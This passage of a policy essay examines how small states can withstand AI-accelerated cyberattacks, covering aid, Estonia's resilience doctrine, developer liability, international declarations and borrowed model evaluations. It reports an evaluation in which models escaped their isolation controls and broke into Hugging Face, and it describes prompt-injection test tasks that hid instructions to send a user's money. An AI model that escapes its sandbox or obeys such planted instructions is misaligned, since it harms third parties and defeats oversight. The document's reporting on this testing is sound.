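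The principles for cyber capacity-building are not legally binding, and they can conflict. Hakmeh, Swali and Collett (2024) point out in *A principles-based approach to cyber capacity-building (CCB)* that lasting results might require the recipient to promise to keep a post filled, which is a condition, and the principles ban conditions. That ban seems meant for political demands, and a recipient should probably welcome a condition that it keep paying a salary.

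The dispute over who should run the money is more political. *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026), a chapter from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes four years of talks in which Iran, Pakistan and Syria supported a permanent UN mechanism or fund, while more states preferred to coordinate existing programmes. India proposed a UN portal, but the United States, New Zealand and others wanted the text to treat it only as an idea under discussion. The talks ended in 2025 with a promise that capacity building would be a key function of a new permanent UN forum. The chapter also finds that many states now both give and receive help, so "donor" and "recipient" often describe a country's role in one project rather than its wealth.

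### From assessment to handover

A typical project has a donor who pays, an implementer (often a consultancy, university or foreign CERT) who does the work, and a recipient whose institutions the project should strengthen. Hakmeh and colleagues work through the steps of an imaginary project that helps a national response team share threat information and act as its country's contact point in a UN directory. The same steps would suit the island.

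The implementer starts with a maturity assessment, a structured review that grades a country's cyber institutions by stage of development. The implementer should reuse any earlier assessment, because an office of two people can spend weeks answering the same questions for different donors. The assessment should produce a short list of gaps that the government accepts and a baseline for measuring progress.

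The next step is to draw up a strategy, or to check that the project fits the country's existing one. Hakmeh and colleagues suggest starting from the desired result and working backwards to the activities that would produce it. They also want approvals in writing. By the end, one office should have a line in the budget and the legal authority to do the work.

Training should leave someone in place who can train a successor. The island has only two officers, so one resignation halves the team. A week's course for both may therefore help less than teaching materials, written procedures and a trainer in the region whom they can call. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend local trainers and a succession plan for the same reason.

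A donor may pay for a monitoring system and three years of licences, leaving the finance ministry with a bill in the fourth year that it may not have planned for. Hakmeh and colleagues therefore prefer free, open-source tools like MISP where possible, and a plan for maintenance, patches and replacement. They also suggest letting the response team choose the platform, since people look after tools they picked. A national exercise then tests the people and the tools together with an urgent warning, and should leave the island with working phone numbers and a clear understanding of who may order a bank to disconnect.

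At handover, the implementer leaves and the government takes over the costs. The best early sign of success is that the response team has set aside its own money for the new work. Hakmeh and colleagues propose going back three years later to check whether the team is still active in the contact network and still sharing information. Many projects look like this on paper, but that doesn't show how often their results last.

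The case for aid holds only if money is what the recipient lacks and someone will keep paying after the donor leaves. In a country of several million people, a few years of help can plausibly build a team that the treasury can afford. For a small island state, round-the-clock cover will always be hard to afford, so a project that ends with a handover may be the wrong design. A donor would do more good by paying the island's share of a regional team for ten years, as Singapore does for its neighbours.

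## The case for strengthening basic defences at home

A regional team can warn the island's bank about an intruder, but someone on the island still has to install the patch, or restore the accounts if the patch comes too late. Supporters of stronger basic defences would fund this work first. They argue that most damage comes through old passwords, outdated servers and other neglected basics, and that AI mainly helps attackers find these openings faster. A government that closes them, and prepares to keep operating when it misses one, has less reason to worry about who owns the best model.

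Agencies with much better access to frontier AI than the island give similar advice. In June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its Five Eyes partners urged organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, strengthen login security and prepare for incidents. They acknowledged that these measures were not new but had become more urgent. The European Central Bank also wrote to bank chief executives about frontier AI, telling them to protect internet-facing systems first, repair known flaws faster and submit their plans by 31 October, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026).

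WannaCry, the worm that disrupted English hospitals in 2017, supports the case for basic defences, since Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. But one case cannot show that most damage comes from known flaws left unpatched, and victims rarely publish how an attacker got in. Even diligent patching does not stop zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before a patch exists.

The fuller case therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out six policies to make attacks "non-decisive", meaning that an intruder may break something but the country carries on while it recovers. Its ten authors come from Estonia's government, two banks, a university, an internet foundation and the software company Nortal. A hospital that can work on paper for two days can do so whether the intruder guessed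 a password or used a zero-day found by a frontier model. Better models could still hurt it by letting attackers come back every week, because staff cannot work on paper for months.

### What 2007 taught Estonia

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and then about three weeks of cyber attacks. *Estonia*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, describes these as the first coordinated, large-scale cyber attack on a state, aimed at government, financial and media systems. Most were denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers send a website so many requests that real users cannot get through. Estonians had trouble reaching banks and news sites, but the services came back when the attacks stopped.

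The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a web page that introduces the paper, concludes from those years that attackers want a democracy to look broken to its own citizens and seldom set out to destroy its systems. It therefore recommends that a government defend the few things whose failure would make the country look broken, rather than try to defend everything equally.

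*Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (Carmichael, 2025) examines how the country made decisions after its cyber crises. Officials relied on what they already knew and communicated openly. Carmichael concludes that governments should plan and innovate in quiet periods because a crisis rushes decisions, which is probably the best reason to choose priorities before an attack.

The 2007 attack is weaker evidence about present dangers, because a flood of requests does less lasting harm than an intruder who wipes a bank's records. The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* credits protective measures for the lack of any major impact so far, though nobody can say how Estonia would have fared without them. It also rates a successful attack with significant effects within two years as likely, and more likely than in its previous assessment.

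### Choosing what must not fail

The first policy is to list the state's essential functions, which Raieste and colleagues call the Minimum Viable State. A function belongs on the list only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, threaten life, public order, constitutional government, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or the nation's trust. Political importance alone does not qualify it. Taxes and benefits can be a few days late, so they go in a second tier with ports, customs and most of the work of large banks. Small firms and local government offices go in a third tier, which has to meet only a minimum standard.

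Raieste and colleagues want the list of functions set out in law, or at least in a national strategy, with a cap on its length. They say the government should also record what each function depends on, who supplies it, where the supplier is and what would replace it. The government can run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supplier with allies under a treaty, or buy commercially with the right to inspect the supplier and end the contract. It should then rehearse the replacement on a published schedule, because they do not think an untested fallback can be relied on.

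They give no costs or staff numbers for any of the six policies, so a small treasury has to make its own estimate. Imagine a state of 300,000 people, about as many as Barbados, whose cabinet picks five functions and writes a manual fallback for each:

- **Emergency calls.** The phone company redirects calls to mobile phones at the fire station. Dispatchers write each call on a card and send ambulances by radio.
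- **The main hospital.** Every six hours it prints each patient's medicines and allergies, so a ward that loses its computers has a list at most six hours old.
- **Power and water.** Engineers drive to substations and pumping stations, work the switches and valves by hand, and report readings by radio.
- **Settlement between banks.** Each evening the banks send the central bank signed totals of what their customers have paid one another. If bank A's customers paid bank B's customers $5 million and received $3 million, a clerk records one transfer of $2 million from A to B.
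- **The population register.** Clerks look people up in an offline copy, record births and deaths on numbered forms, and type them in later.

Shoppers would also need cash if cards stopped working. Supplying 300,000 people with $20 a day for three days would take $18 million in banknotes, which the central bank would have to keep in its vaults and be able to deliver.

The hospital might rehearse first, with one ward working on paper for four hours while its computers stay on in the next room in case a patient is at risk. The nurses may discover that the printer runs on the network that has supposedly failed, or that the emergency phone list is stored on it. The hospital fixes these problems and tries again at night. Later the government should rehearse two failures at once, because the plans may all rely on the same radio channel or the same few engineers.

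If three people spend ten days writing each plan, the five plans take 150 working days. Two half-day rehearsals a year for each of the five functions, with twenty staff at each rehearsal, take another 100 days, and a full-time coordinator adds about 220. The first-year total is about 470 days, or a little over two full-time jobs, falling to about one and a half in later years. A response team with two desks open around the clock would need at least ten. Radios, printing and storage cost extra, but a state this size could probably afford them.

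The population register does not fit the test very well. Raieste and colleagues name it as a top-tier function, but a clerk can register a birth a week late without putting lives at risk. In Estonia, so many services rely on digital identity that losing the register could stop them too. In a country where people still show a paper card at the counter, the cabinet could leave the register off the list and protect something else. Losing it would do less harm there, and more staff remember how to work on paper.

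Manual fallbacks also do nothing about theft. An intruder who copies the hospital's records still has them after the computers come back.

### Identity, standards and emergency powers

The second policy covers the services that other systems rely on: digital identity, electronic signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit logs and secure hosting. Raieste and colleagues want the state to secure one shared set of these very well, so that ministries don't each build their own login. This requires a law naming the services, permanent engineers and a treaty with any foreign country that hosts a copy of the main registers. For a country starting from nothing, this is probably the most expensive of the six policies.

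It also gives attackers one very attractive target. Raieste and colleagues answer that the whole system should not depend on any single product, that registers should stay separate, and that officials should digitally sign every important record so that tampering can be detected. Estonia had to test part of this in 2017, after a flaw turned up in the chip on its identity cards. As a precaution, the government suspended the certificates used to prove identity online on about 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The country kept running because people had other ways to prove who they were. This is good evidence for having a second method, though a shutdown by an attacker would be harder to manage than a suspension the government chose.

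The third policy sets a short list of security controls that every regulated organisation must have, even if its own risk assessment finds them unnecessary. Independent auditors check the most important systems, and a regulator can order an organisation to shut down an unsafe system or switch to its fallback. Parliament has to create that power and give the courts a quick way to review its use. The regulator needs auditors, and the firms pay for most of the repairs.

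The order to stop works only where customers can use another provider. On the island, stopping the only bank would cause much of the disruption an attacker wants. Raieste and colleagues also recommend using government contracts to make suppliers meet a higher standard. This is cheap and sensible for a state that is a big customer, but the island buys too little for it to work.

The fourth policy gives defenders legal powers in advance, because attackers now often exploit a new flaw within days. Suppose monitoring software detects at 3 a.m. that a server in a local government office is sending thousands of files abroad. Without such powers, the duty officer may have to wake the office's manager and a lawyer before disconnecting it. The policy would let the response team isolate the server at once and have a judge review the decision later. Raieste and colleagues would let software handle minor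 cases without waiting for a person, but they are more careful about hospitals and payment systems, where a false alarm can do serious harm.

Besides a statute, the government needs an up-to-date map of its systems, staff on duty at night and software that sorts through alarms. It should also retire systems that nobody owns and limit how many logins each regulated firm may expose to the internet. Its legal powers stop at the border, so the island could cut its connection to its American cloud supplier but could not order any action on the supplier's servers. It would have to negotiate any such action in the contract.

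Strengthening basic defences relies on AI for much of the work, including sorting alarms and rewriting old code, so the case for access still partly holds. Raieste and colleagues think the systems a country builds around a model matter more than the model itself. That is plausible for sorting alarms but less so for finding zero-days.

### Reservists and early disclosure

Under the fifth policy, the government plans its cyber workforce as a single body of professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens. It also runs shared services for small firms and pools the rarest skills with allies. The law has to specify who can call up reservists, whether employers must release them and who is liable for any damage a reservist causes. A reserve costs much less than a permanent payroll, but its members need regular exercises with the response team. Schools also have to teach people to check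 where a message came from.

Gert Auväärt of Estonia's Information System Authority wrote that the authority had activated its cyber reserve three times and tested it in large exercises. Other countries may struggle to staff a reserve. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 43 percent of organisations in Europe and Central Asia, and 49 percent worldwide, said they lacked critical people and skills. A volunteer in a small state may also be the only security specialist at a bank or power company. In a national attack, the government and the employer would both want that person at the same time, so a reserve can have fewer people available than have signed up.

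The sixth policy is to tell the public early. Public bodies and essential operators would have 24 hours to disclose a serious incident, using messages drafted in advance and an official channel citizens already knew, so that rumours had little time to spread. In Taiwan, ministries answer a rumour with a signed clarification within roughly an hour, and Sweden has had an agency for countering foreign influence campaigns since 2022. Raieste and colleagues also want independent oversight of defensive tools, so that governments do not use them against their own citizens. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to check which officials looked at their personal data.

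The cost is low because the government needs only a disclosure law, an oversight body and perhaps two or three people to run the channel. But officials know very little on the first day of an incident. Ghana's central bank governor spoke of "agent swarm" attacks before the bank had confirmed any use of AI. A government can reduce the risk of premature claims by announcing which services are down and when it expects them back, and leaving the cause until later. It should also keep technical details of an unpatched flaw out of the announcement.

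### Whether the doctrine travels

Estonia spent two decades building its digital identity system before it published this doctrine. As an EU member, it also gets much of its security law from the EU. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act adds shared help with large incidents, including a reserve of private response firms. As a NATO member, Estonia hosts the alliance's cyber defence research centre and its large annual exercise, Locked Shields.

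Moldova, with about 2.4 million people, is a candidate for EU membership and is not in NATO. It can pass a law listing essential functions as easily as Estonia can, but it has much less shared support to draw on. *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, describes cyber attacks on government services, infrastructure and elections across the EU's neighbourhood. It recommends that the EU start practical cooperation with countries before they join. The imaginary island is even further from such help. The parts of the doctrine that depend on allies, such as keeping copies of registers abroad or pooling specialists, would take it the most effort.

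Cyprus, which has about a million people and is not in NATO, is a good test of how far EU membership helps by itself. *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (Cyprus Mail, 28 October 2026) covered a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The report found Cyprus's rules fairly demanding, with an early warning due within six hours of an incident and a fuller notification within 72. The EU's NIS2 directive allows 24 hours for the early warning. But the report urged Cyprus to make sure its institutions can respond effectively as AI speeds up attacks.

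That concern seems reasonable. Cyprus wrote NIS2 into national law in April 2025, which raised the number of organisations under supervision from 70 to around 600, according to the Digital Security Authority's *Threat Landscape Amid Hybrid Conflicts*. If each needed a ten-day audit every two years, the country would need 3,000 days of auditing a year, or about 14 full-time auditors, compared with fewer than two for 70 organisations. The Digital Security Authority was still holding workshops with ENISA in February 2026 to develop the national cyber crisis plan that NIS2 requires. The European Commission's *NIS2 Directive Cyprus* lists office hours of 07:30 to 16:00 for the country's official contact point, although CBN's *Increased cyberattack threats recorded due to geopolitical factors* reports that the authority's director told parliament the authority is permanently ready to respond.

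Cypriot firms were not noticeably safer by the autumn of 2025. KiprInform's *Cyberattacks hit one in three people and over half of businesses* reports that 53 percent of 459 businesses surveyed had suffered an attack or breach in the past year, up from 47 percent in 2024. About half of those hit lost money. In a separate survey of the public, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms face cyberattack every eight days as threat levels rise* (2026), only 15 percent had taken part in cyber security training and 74 percent did not know it existed. The new law was only months old, so these figures show how far Cyprus had to go but are weak evidence of whether the law works.

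Defenders of the doctrine can reply, mostly correctly, that Cyprus is struggling with the expensive parts, and that a country can list five functions and run ten rehearsals a year without a digital identity system, an alliance or 14 auditors. The main difficulty is political, because a cabinet that picks five functions has to tell every other ministry that its service can wait, and it has to let a hospital look bad in a rehearsal.

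It also helps that the authors have the least to gain financially from the cheap advice. Raieste, the first author, heads Nortal's public-sector business worldwide, and Priit Liivak is its chief technologist for government. Several of the other authors are officials describing a system they help to run. Nortal could profit if governments replaced old software or built new identity services, but it has much less to gain from a hospital that practises with paper charts. A small state should therefore get a second opinion on the software and identity recommendations.

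The same rehearsals prepare a country for other kinds of failure. The hospital would use its printed medicine lists if a foreign supplier switched off its software or a storm cut the cable to the mainland. The rehearsals would not help much against impersonation fraud, because no system fails and so nobody knows to start the backup procedures.

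## The case for reducing the risk at its source

Model access, regional help and better basic defences all leave most of the work to the country under attack. It still needs officers who answer the phone, a treasury that can pay and citizens who believe official announcements. Some people who study AI governance therefore want developers to remove more of the danger before a model reaches anyone. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, complained in July 2026 that whole societies were being experimented on "without a plan and without consent" (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

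The argument has four premises:

1. Some harm from powerful models will get past any safeguard, so countries will have to absorb it.
2. Absorbing harm takes competent institutions, technical staff, money and public trust.
3. Many developing countries will not have enough of these by 2030, even if rich countries do.
4. People can use a released model inside those countries, or against them from abroad.

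Even if rich countries can adapt to a release, it may be unsafe elsewhere. A developer or regulator that has checked only how rich countries would cope has therefore not shown that the release is safe.

The argument's most important premise, that developing countries will lack the means, is also its weakest, though there is good evidence for part of it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. But "developing countries" also include India, which has plenty of engineers, and Ghana, which largely contained its attacks in nine days. Poor countries can also use defences made elsewhere, such as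 software patches, if somebody installs them. And thieves have less to steal where few people bank online. The argument still holds in a narrower form, because it requires only that some populous countries be both exposed and badly equipped.

Holding a model back would not necessarily help those countries, since they would also wait longer for its benefits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Microsoft has a commercial interest in that view, but Rwanda's call-centre nurses would probably share it. The most useful measures would slow dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits, more than helpful ones.

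### Testing and staged release

Before release, an evaluator can test how far a model gets in breaking into practice networks. Whether the result applies to poorer countries depends on what those networks look like. A model that fails against a well-run bank may get into one that installs patches four months late and has nobody watching at night. Evaluators could also test the model on badly run networks, and the difference in results would show how much more dangerous it is for countries with weak defences.

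Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cyber evaluation in which its own models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target the company. A rule that applied only at release would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI now wants governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before deployment.

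A small state can run a test that the big institutes are likely to skip, even though it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic submit to one. A UN scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A few teachers and a security officer could check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in their creole as reliably as it does in English, and send the failures to the developer.

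Under a staged release, the makers of widely used software get the model first so they can find and fix flaws in their products. Response teams and essential services get it next, and the public gets it after most of them have installed the patches. Anthropic did the first part of this with Mythos. But a developer decides when each stage ends, and it has little commercial reason to wait for the slowest countries. It could set a condition for ending a stage in advance, such as four-fifths of the vulnerable servers visible in low-income countries having the patch. Researchers can often check this by scanning the internet.

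When researchers find a software flaw, they usually tell the maker privately and publish the details after a set period. The trend in late 2026 is towards shorter periods. On 16 November Anthropic cut its own from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Suppose the island's software vendor needs 20 days to write a patch for a serious flaw, and the bank needs another 40 to get it installed. The bank would be protected on day 60, which is 30 days before publication under the old policy. Under the new one, attackers could read about the flaw for 30 days before the bank was protected.

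The shorter period may still be right, because secrecy protects nobody once attackers have found the same flaw. Separate groups can find the same flaw independently, as the security firms Calif and Wiz recently did with a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The island cannot lengthen Anthropic's deadline, so it would do better to shorten its own 40 days.

### Notice to response teams abroad

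The PHP case also shows that early notice can protect organisations that are slow to patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies including Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. Cloudflare filters traffic on its way to many websites, so it can block attacks on a site whose owner has not yet installed the patch. A small ministry whose website uses such a filter gets some protection without doing anything.

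OpenAI used the case to write a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This is sensible because they know the code and who depends on it, but it gives foreign governments no right to a warning. A CERT in a small country would have to persuade each group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, to add it to the list of those warned early.

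Maintainers have a good reason to keep that list short. If 190 national teams each had a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99<sup>190</sup>, or about 85 percent. With ten regional contacts it would be about 10 percent. Those ten could get the technical details, while the national teams were told only to expect an urgent PHP update on Tuesday and have someone at work to install it. Even that would give an attacker with a strong model a place to start looking, so the notice should go out days rather than weeks ahead.

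CERTs need notice of what a new model can do, as well as of particular flaws. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), an American commentary on Anthropic's decision to hold back its model, calls for a threat fusion centre, an office that combines warnings from several sources. Small states could gain a lot if such an office shared its warnings abroad. Of the measures aimed at developers, early notice is the easiest for a small state to get, because it requires little from the developer and the state needs only a trustworthy contact, which a regional network can supply.

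### Making developers pay

At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". A buyer could reasonably ask for this in a contract. The switch would stop a faulty model from running in Barbados, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from using the same model against Barbados.

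The EU has the most developed law on who pays when software causes harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and it owes no less because a hacker exploited the flaw. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the maker's EU representative.

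The directive would do little to help the island's bank, even if the island belonged to the EU, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data that was not purely for professional use. A patient hurt when hospital software fails can claim, but not a customer who only loses money. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Suing the developer of a model used in an attack would be harder still, because the victim would have to show which model the attacker used and why it was defective.

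A levy would make every developer pay a small share of its revenue into a fund for defence and recovery, whether or not anyone could trace a particular attack to its model. A rate of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year for every $100 billion of annual revenue, enough to pay 200 teams of ten people at $50,000 a person. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea already pay into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. A flat levy gives developers no reason to be careful, though, so the rate would have to rise for models that do badly in tests. The money could go into the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed. No small state could raise much by itself. If the islanders spend $200,000 a year on AI, a 1 percent tax would raise only $2,000.

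### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the Finnish president's website. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Iceland, Estonia, Moldova, Singapore and Kenya were among the first supporters, and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission had signed, though signing creates no enforceable commitments.

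France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, which AI companies also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, lists nine states and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The list was still open, and by 23 November President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

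The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. This promise is minor, but it may be the most useful one for small states because it would help countries that cannot test models themselves. The signatories also support rapid alert systems that build on existing cyber response arrangements. However, developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they promised shutdown mechanisms only for models within their control. Governments merely recognised that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

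The declaration sets no common limit on how much risk is acceptable, and the French group CeSIA considers it weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. Washington has preferred a looser approach. In September President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

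Guterres made the broadest proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November, when he asked UN members to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight and help for countries that cannot apply them alone. He wants the framework ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that AI companies should be accountable in the way makers of aircraft and medicines are.

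But Gill had said of the framework beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, which leaves much of the work to the countries that are short of staff. Common test methods could still save them effort. Guterres argued in July that once countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal through.

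### Whether small states can make any of this happen

Sceptics reply that a small state cannot enforce such rules on a foreign developer. A Barbadian court could order a Californian company to pay, but the company may own nothing in Barbados and could stop selling there with little loss of revenue. Open-weight models are an even harder problem because once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer cannot recall them or switch them off, and users can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but did not agree on a remedy.

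Small states could get some of what they want through larger markets. Macron argued in a video message to the Barbados summit that accepting the Paris principles should be a condition of market access. If the EU adopted that rule, a developer would have to comply or give up its European customers. Small states would benefit without imposing a rule of their own, since a company that has tested a model thoroughly for Europe has little reason to sell a less safe version elsewhere. The Paris principles are so loose, however, that companies could meet the condition without changing much. The condition would also put pressure on a company that publishes open weights if it sells other services in Europe, but it would have to apply before publication, because no later rule could undo the downloads.

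Buying together would give small states a little more influence, though even fifteen islands together are a tiny customer. They could gain more through the development banks that finance many of their purchases. If the World Bank required early warning and an off switch in every AI contract it helped to pay for, suppliers would face the same demand in dozens of countries.

Small states have the most weight in votes. The 108 members of the Forum of Small States could carry a simple majority in the General Assembly, but budgets and other important questions need two-thirds, or 129 votes if everyone votes. Finding the other 21 looks possible, since 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The Assembly cannot bind companies or force the United States or China to join a levy, but it could set up an office that passes warnings to every national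 response team, and pay for it from the UN budget. The office would also help against open-weight models, because response teams can act on a warning whoever built the model.

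## Can a country rely on other people's assessments of AI models?

A warning that a new model is dangerous helps the island only if someone there can tell whether, and how soon, the danger applies to the local bank. Foreign institutes answer part of this by publishing detailed tests for free. How much the island can rely on their work depends on how closely someone has to examine the model to answer the question.

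### What each level of assessment takes

The cheapest way to assess a model is to read what others have found. One technically minded official could probably keep up with the main testers' findings in a day a week, which would cost $10,000 a year at a salary of $50,000. Two groups of experts have condensed much of the material. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has come out about once a year since January 2025, with advisers from some thirty countries, including Kenya and Rwanda. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members serving in a personal capacity. The panel found that models are less safe in many languages. Both groups summarise other people's research and do not run a testing laboratory.

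A country can test a public model at home with an account, some local speakers and someone who can write simple programs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks that eight countries and the European Commission gave to two models in nine languages. A country adding its own language would translate the 158 tasks and have speakers read 316 transcripts. At an hour per translation and ten minutes per transcript, with two people reading each one, that is about 264 hours, or seven and a half weeks for one person. The wages would come to less than $10,000. The total cost would be somewhat higher, because the participants found the software tools in the tests harder to translate than the tasks themselves.

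Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent, because only the developer has the model. Even the US government needs it. According to Chatham House, an order that President Trump signed around the start of June asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, but companies may refuse. Pre-release testing also requires specialists who can build realistic networks for a model to attack. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which also tests for dangers other than cyberattacks. Running a test is cheap by comparison. Ten attempts using 100 million tokens each would cost $10,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens.

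The deepest assessment examines a model's parameters, its training and the company's safeguards. For most leading models, evaluators would have to work inside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out how to make such work credible. It says the company should not own the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The evaluators should also disclose their methods and how much access they had. The letter gives no staff numbers, but it asks for several organisations with expertise in each main area of risk, which is far more than a small state could provide. A university could examine an open-weight model without permission if it had the computers and the experts.

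A ministry that reads assessments but does no testing of its own can use the same conditions to judge a report. It can ask who paid the testers, what the company let them see, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable findings.

### What the British test showed

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a good example of what a small state can get for free. The institute published it within about a week of Anthropic announcing the model on 7 April 2026. One of the evaluation's two kinds of test was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

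The other kind of test was a cyber range, a practice network that imitates a real organisation's computers. The institute's range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so we can infer little from that failure about whether it could attack a power station.

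Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, since a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent would fit the result. A bank can still act on the result, because if the rate is 30 percent, an attacker who makes five separate attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>).

The institute's main caveat is that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended system, only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. This seriously limits how far the result applies to a large London bank. The island's thinly staffed bank looks much more like the test network, so the British finding may well apply better to the island than to much of Britain.

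Mythos also did better the more tokens it could use, and the institute expected further gains above its limit of 100 million. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers spend using them. A small testing team could underestimate a model by using too few tokens. If the island repeated the test with a hundredth of the tokens, Mythos would look weaker than it is, and the officers might take fewer precautions.

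A borrowed assessment also goes out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. A newer version of Mythos has since cleared all the institute's simulations. A doubling time of 4.7 months means nearly sixfold growth in a year, so a ministry can't rely mainly on an annual summary for information on cyber attacks and has to follow the testers' results month by month.

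### What the network of institutes offers

The AI security institutes have had a joint network since 2024, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members confirmed a new name and a narrower, more technical mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They completed their first guide to good testing practice in July 2026.

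The network's joint tests have concentrated on language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an early one, in which members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues then tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led a separate strand on cyber attacks. Some tasks asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others gave it an innocent job, such as reading a file, and hid an instruction in the file to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it did the job and ignored the hidden instruction. Two other models judged the results, then people who knew the language checked them.

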